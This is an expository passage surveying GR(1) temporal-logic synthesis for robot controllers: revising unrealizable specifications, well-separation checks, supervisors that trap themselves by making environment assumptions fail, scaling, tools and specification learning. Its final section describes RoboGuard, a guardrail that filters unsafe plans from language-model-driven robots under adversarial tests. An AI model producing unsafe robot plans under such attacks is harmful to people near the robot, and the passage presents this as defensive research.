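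In their example, a factory robot must keep visiting a stockroom and two workstations while staying out of any occupied workstation. It steers like a unicycle and cannot stop. The task is realizable on the region map, but not on the 2.2-million-state grid that includes the robot's dynamics, because someone can step into a workstation when the robot is too close to turn away.

The program took 1,020 seconds to find revisions covering 2,040 states of the counterstrategy, and summarized them for the user as distances. The user must accept that workstation 1 never becomes occupied when the robot is within 1.32 metres of it, and that workstation 2 never becomes occupied when the robot is within 1.44 metres. A further revision prevents the environment from turning the robot away forever by repeatedly changing which workstation is occupied. With all these revisions, the task is realizable, and the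 simulated robot completed it.

These revisions put much of the burden on the people in the factory. The workspace is only 5 metres across, so they would have to watch the robot over a large part of it before stepping into a workstation. DeCastro and colleagues recognize that automatic revisions may no longer match what the user wanted, so the program asks before adding them.

Kantaros, Malencia and Pappas (2020), in *Reactive Temporal Logic Planning for Multiple Robots in Unknown Occupancy Grid Maps*, avoid discrete abstractions of the robot's dynamics. They object that methods using such abstractions prove correctness only for the abstraction, which leaves a gap between the plan and the physical robot. Their robots build the map as they drive. The algorithm breaks the team's LTL task into point-to-point trips and replans them as the map grows, so it does not need the fully known floor plan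 that the 2009 paper required. However, the unknown obstacles do not move, so the robots react to what they learn about the building and not to a target like Nemo, who can come and go.

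## Faulty specifications, computing cost and later use

A controller can satisfy its specification without ever doing the task, because the robot also wins the synthesis game if it stops the environment from meeting a liveness assumption. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention this possibility in a parenthesis in their 2009 article. The algorithm gives no warning, because such a controller correctly solves the game.

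The Nemo task has this loophole if the user adds the assumption □◇nemo, which means that Nemo always turns up again. The sensor reading cannot change outside regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, so if the robot parks in region 9 without having seen Nemo, the reading stays at "not seen" forever. The new assumption is then false, and the robot satisfies the specification without searching another room.

A specification is well-separated if the robot can never force the environment to break the environment's own assumptions. The original Nemo specification is well-separated because its only liveness assumption is True and the environment can always legally leave the reading as it is.

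Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert devised an automatic check for well-separation that reuses the synthesis algorithm. It keeps the environment assumptions, removes the robot's initial and safety conditions, and replaces the robot's goals with □◇False, which no robot can achieve. The robot can then win only by making the environment break an assumption. If it can do so from at least one state reachable under the environment assumptions, the specification is not well-separated.

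Another remedy is to change the synthesis algorithm. In 2019 Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck published a version of GR(1) synthesis whose controllers always leave the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions. In the altered Nemo task, such a controller would have to keep returning to the search regions, since Nemo can reappear only there.

### A delivery robot that never finishes

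David Conner, who co-designed the atomic controllers and shared his code for the 2009 article, later ran into this loophole. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized supervisors, programs that decide which robot capability to run next, such as planning a path or picking up an item. The supervisor activates one capability at a time, and the environment then reports whether it completed or failed.

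An adversarial environment could report failure every time, and then no supervisor could guarantee the task. The specification therefore needs a condition about retries. Conner and colleagues compared two:

- **Fair-Outcome** adds an environment assumption for each capability that can fail, □◇(active ⇒ ○completed). The intended meaning is that repeated attempts eventually succeed.
- **System-Goal** adds no assumption. It weakens the robot's goal to □◇(task finished ∨ a capability has just failed).

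They tried versions with and without a "pending" proposition, which is true from when the robot activates a capability until the capability finishes. They also compared two encodings, one with a separate proposition for each capability and one that numbers the capabilities in binary.

Their six comparisons came from four domains: a coffee maker with and without failures, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot with and without doors to open, and a quadcopter that flies through gates. The coffee maker without failures tests only the encodings. The other five gave these results:

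| Task | System-Goal, no pending | Fair-Outcome, no pending | Fair-Outcome, pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with failures | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| River crossing | Controller | Unrealizable | Controller |
| Delivery without doors | Controller | Unrealizable | Realizable, but can get trapped |
| Delivery with doors | Controller | Unrealizable | Realizable, but can get trapped |
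| Quadcopter | Controller | Controller | Realizable, but can get trapped |

For delivery with doors, the Fair-Outcome results cover only the binary encoding, because no run with the other encoding finished within ten hours. System-Goal without the pending proposition was the only formulation that gave executable controllers under both encodings in all six comparisons.

The Fair-Outcome assumption does not work in the river and delivery tasks because the supervisor must log each failure before it tries again. While it logs, the failed capability is inactive, so "active ⇒ ○completed" is automatically true. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail and still satisfy the assumption. The coffee maker can retry immediately, so the environment cannot satisfy the assumption this way.

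The pending proposition closes the gap by staying true while the robot logs the failure. But the environment can report completion only for a capability that the robot has activated. If the robot stops activating the capability, the proposition stays true, the environment cannot report completion, and the assumption fails forever, so the robot wins the game.

The delivery robot is supposed to bring butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. One of its synthesized strategies contains a loop of three states (72, 73 and 83) in which the robot keeps activating "place item" and never activates "move" again. The pending proposition for "move" stays true. No transition leaves the loop, and the task is unfinished in all three states.

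Conner and colleagues wrote an auditing program that finds such loops in the synthesized automaton. It first follows every transition from the starting state, checking that each activation gets exactly one outcome and that no state is a dead end. It then groups the states into strongly connected components, sets of states that can all reach one another. If a component contains a cycle but has no path to a cycle in which the goal is true, the program reports a trap and stops before building the controller. The computation grows linearly with the number of states and transitions.

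The strategy with the three-state loop contained 12 traps. Among the delivery strategies without doors, the audit found a trap in all 44 that used Fair-Outcome with the pending proposition. Peak memory use during synthesis was little help in detecting the problem, because it was within 6% of that for the sound System-Goal specifications.

As a repair, Conner and colleagues gave the robot an extra goal of retrying every pending capability, but the strategy kept the same transitions, including the trap. Once the environment assumption has failed, the robot no longer has to meet any liveness goals, so adding another has no effect.

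Every strategy with a trap came from a specification that was not well-separated, but the coffee maker and river specifications with the pending proposition also failed the well-separation check and still produced usable controllers. The check can also flag behavior the robot would never exhibit. It rejected the System-Goal delivery specifications for assuming that the robot never carries two items, because the check ignores the robot's own rule against picking up a second one. Restating the assumption as a condition on the next state removed the warning and left the strategies unchanged.

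Passing the audit means that a path to the goal always remains, but the robot may never take it. System-Goal requires the robot to finish only if the total number of failures is finite, so the robot need not finish if a capability keeps failing. This weaker requirement explains some of the formulation's success.

Conner and colleagues flew the quadcopter more than a dozen times with System-Goal controllers in both encodings. On several flights the tracking system briefly lost the quadcopter's position. Each time, the trajectory capability reported a failure, and the supervisor logged it and landed the aircraft as intended. The flights show that the recovery branch works on hardware, but they do not measure its reliability because the researchers did not systematically count outcomes for each controller.

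### Explaining and repairing unrealizable specifications

Synthesis detects an unrealizable specification, but the 2009 algorithm reports only that no controller exists. Vasumathi Raman and Kress-Gazit later developed ways to narrow the cause to a minimal set of conflicting requirements. For the first version of the herding task, such a set would show the user which three rules conflict.

Counterstrategies, which DeCastro and colleagues used to revise specifications automatically, can also help people understand why a specification is unrealizable. Maoz and Ringert used them this way while developing a controller for a real Lego robot, described in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016).

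Repairing an infeasible specification requires changing the task, the assumptions or the robot. Tumova and colleagues cite examples of each. Fainekos revised the specification until it became feasible, and other researchers looked for a plan that violates it as little as possible. Li and colleagues added environment assumptions. Adam Pacheck and Kress-Gazit added skills to the robot. Meng and Kress-Gazit later used this kind of repair while a robot was running.

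A new liveness assumption may be one that the robot can break, so the user should repeat the well-separation check after adding one.

### How the number of states grows

The herding task has 35 regions, three sensors and three actions, which give 35 × 8 × 8 = 2,240 combinations before the other rules exclude any. Ten more yes-or-no sensors would raise the number to about 2.3 million. A running time that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the number of sensors.

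The hardest quadcopter specification combined Fair-Outcome, the pending proposition and the binary encoding. Conner and colleagues got no answer from synthesis within 24 hours on their usual workstation. A much faster machine needed 16.6 hours and produced an automaton of 677 states, which then failed the audit. On that same machine, each of the two specifications they flew took less than 11 seconds from start to finish. All three describe the same quadcopter, so the way a user states a task can matter as much as the size of the robot.

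Symbolic representation avoids listing states one by one. The usual data structure is a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one proposition at a time and merges identical branches. A diagram representing every state in which the robot is in region 9 tests only the propositions for the region, however many sensors there are.

The drawback is that computing time becomes hard to predict, because the size of a diagram depends on the order in which it tests the propositions. For one delivery specification, the slowest order that Conner and colleagues tried took 99 times as long as the fastest. Using fewer propositions does not always reduce the time. The binary encoding, which uses fewer, was faster in five of their six System-Goal comparisons without the pending proposition, but slower on average in the river puzzle.

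**Decomposition** splits the game into smaller ones. *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (Dathathri and Murray, 2017) turns a game with n goals into n + 1 independent games that separate processors can solve at the same time. In n of these games, the robot only has to get from one goal to the next.

This works only if each goal is true in exactly one state. Otherwise the robot might reach a goal in a state from which it cannot reach the next goal, so the games would no longer be independent. The Nemo task does not meet this condition, since "region 1 or Nemo seen" is true in five states. In the remaining game, the robot can win only by blocking an environment assumption. Dathathri and Murray accept such a win as a solution, so their method has the same loophole as the original algorithm.

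**Receding-horizon planning** computes a strategy for only the next part of the task, then repeats this as the robot advances. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray developed a version for GR(1) that first checks whether the short plans can be joined into a complete solution. Each computation is smaller, but the method may fail to find a controller even when one exists. Tumova and colleagues note that methods which avoid analysing the whole problem at once often have this limitation.

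### Tools and rival methods

Several research groups turned GR(1) synthesis into software that others could use. LTLMoP, from Kress-Gazit's group at Cornell, translates a task into a hybrid controller and runs it on a real or simulated robot. TuLiP, a Python toolbox developed at the California Institute of Technology, includes receding-horizon planning. Rüdiger Ehlers and Vasumathi Raman designed the synthesis program slugs so that other researchers could extend it, and Conner and colleagues added the well-separation check.

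In 2018 Kress-Gazit, Morteza Lahijanian and Raman reviewed research on such methods, covering specification languages, discrete abstractions and synthesis algorithms for robots. By June 2026, when Tumova and colleagues published their survey, GR(1) was one of many options. They place it among the graph- and game-based methods, which they consider best suited to long-term task planning and high-level decisions.

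Unlike GR(1), signal temporal logic applies to continuous signals and can set deadlines, such as reaching a room within 60 seconds. It also scores each trajectory by how far it satisfies or violates the formula, and an optimization program can maximize that score. One method adds yes-or-no variables and can find the best trajectory if the robot's dynamics and constraints are linear or convex, but the number of variables grows with longer trajectories and more complex formulas. Another method follows gradients and works better for complicated robots, but it may find only a locally best trajectory.

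Sampling-based planners try many possible motions and check the resulting paths against the formula. They usually avoid building a full discrete abstraction, which helps with robots that have many joints. Control barrier functions work at a lower level, restricting the robot's control inputs so that it never leaves a safe set.

Basic trajectory optimization and sampling methods plan one motion, whereas GR(1) synthesis produces a response to every permitted sensor reading. Tumova and colleagues observe that many leading systems combine approaches, with a discrete planner choosing the steps and a continuous method carrying them out.

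### Help with writing specifications

Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that writing formulas in the restricted form takes experience and is not always intuitive. They planned interfaces that would be easier to use. LTLMoP lets users write tasks in structured English, a limited set of sentence forms that it translates into logic. Other researchers built a graphical interface for LTL missions.

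Maoz and Ringert used patterns for common requirements, such as "A happens between B and C". A program translated the patterns into GR(1) and added the extra propositions the patterns needed. The forklift specification began as six informal requirements, including "do not run into obstacles" and "always keep on delivering cargo". The first complete version had 12 guarantees and seven assumptions. Synthesis took about two seconds, so most of the effort went into deciding what to specify.

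One of their assumptions is that a forklift that is turning or backing away from an obstacle will eventually get clear, unless it decides to stop or drive forward. The "unless" clause means that the environment does not have to let the forklift get clear if it abandons the maneuver. The Fair-Outcome assumption with the pending proposition had no such exception.

Recent work uses language models to translate ordinary English into temporal logic, sometimes with guarantees about the translation's accuracy. Another approach is to learn the formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) built a tool that tries GR(1) formulas in order of increasing complexity until one separates the good runs from the bad.

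They tested it on 60 GR(1) specifications, mostly for hardware, with 20 good and 20 bad runs for each. The tool found a realizable formula for all 60 within a three-minute limit per specification. A general LTL learner solved 33 of them, and three of its formulas were unrealizable. The new tool also found formulas for 38 of another 60 specifications outside the GR(1) form.

A formula that separates 40 short runs may still differ from what the designer intended, and it may not be well-separated. Kouteili and colleagues allow only environment propositions in liveness assumptions, but the Nemo robot can still violate the assumption □◇nemo, which meets that restriction.

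### Guardrails for robots run by language models

Language models can also plan a robot's actions directly from a spoken or written request, but they sometimes propose unsafe plans. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Zachary Ravichandran, Alexander Robey, Pappas and colleagues presented RoboGuard, a system that uses temporal logic to filter such plans. A separate, trusted language model first uses a description of the robot's surroundings to turn general safety rules into temporal-logic constraints for that place. A synthesis program then checks the proposed plan against the constraints. If the plan conflicts with them, the program produces one that satisfies them while departing as little as possible from the user's request.

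In simulated and real-world tests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans. The synthesis step guarantees only that the plan satisfies the constraints given to that step. If the trusted model translates a rule incorrectly or omits a hazard, the robot can follow the resulting formula exactly and still act unsafely.
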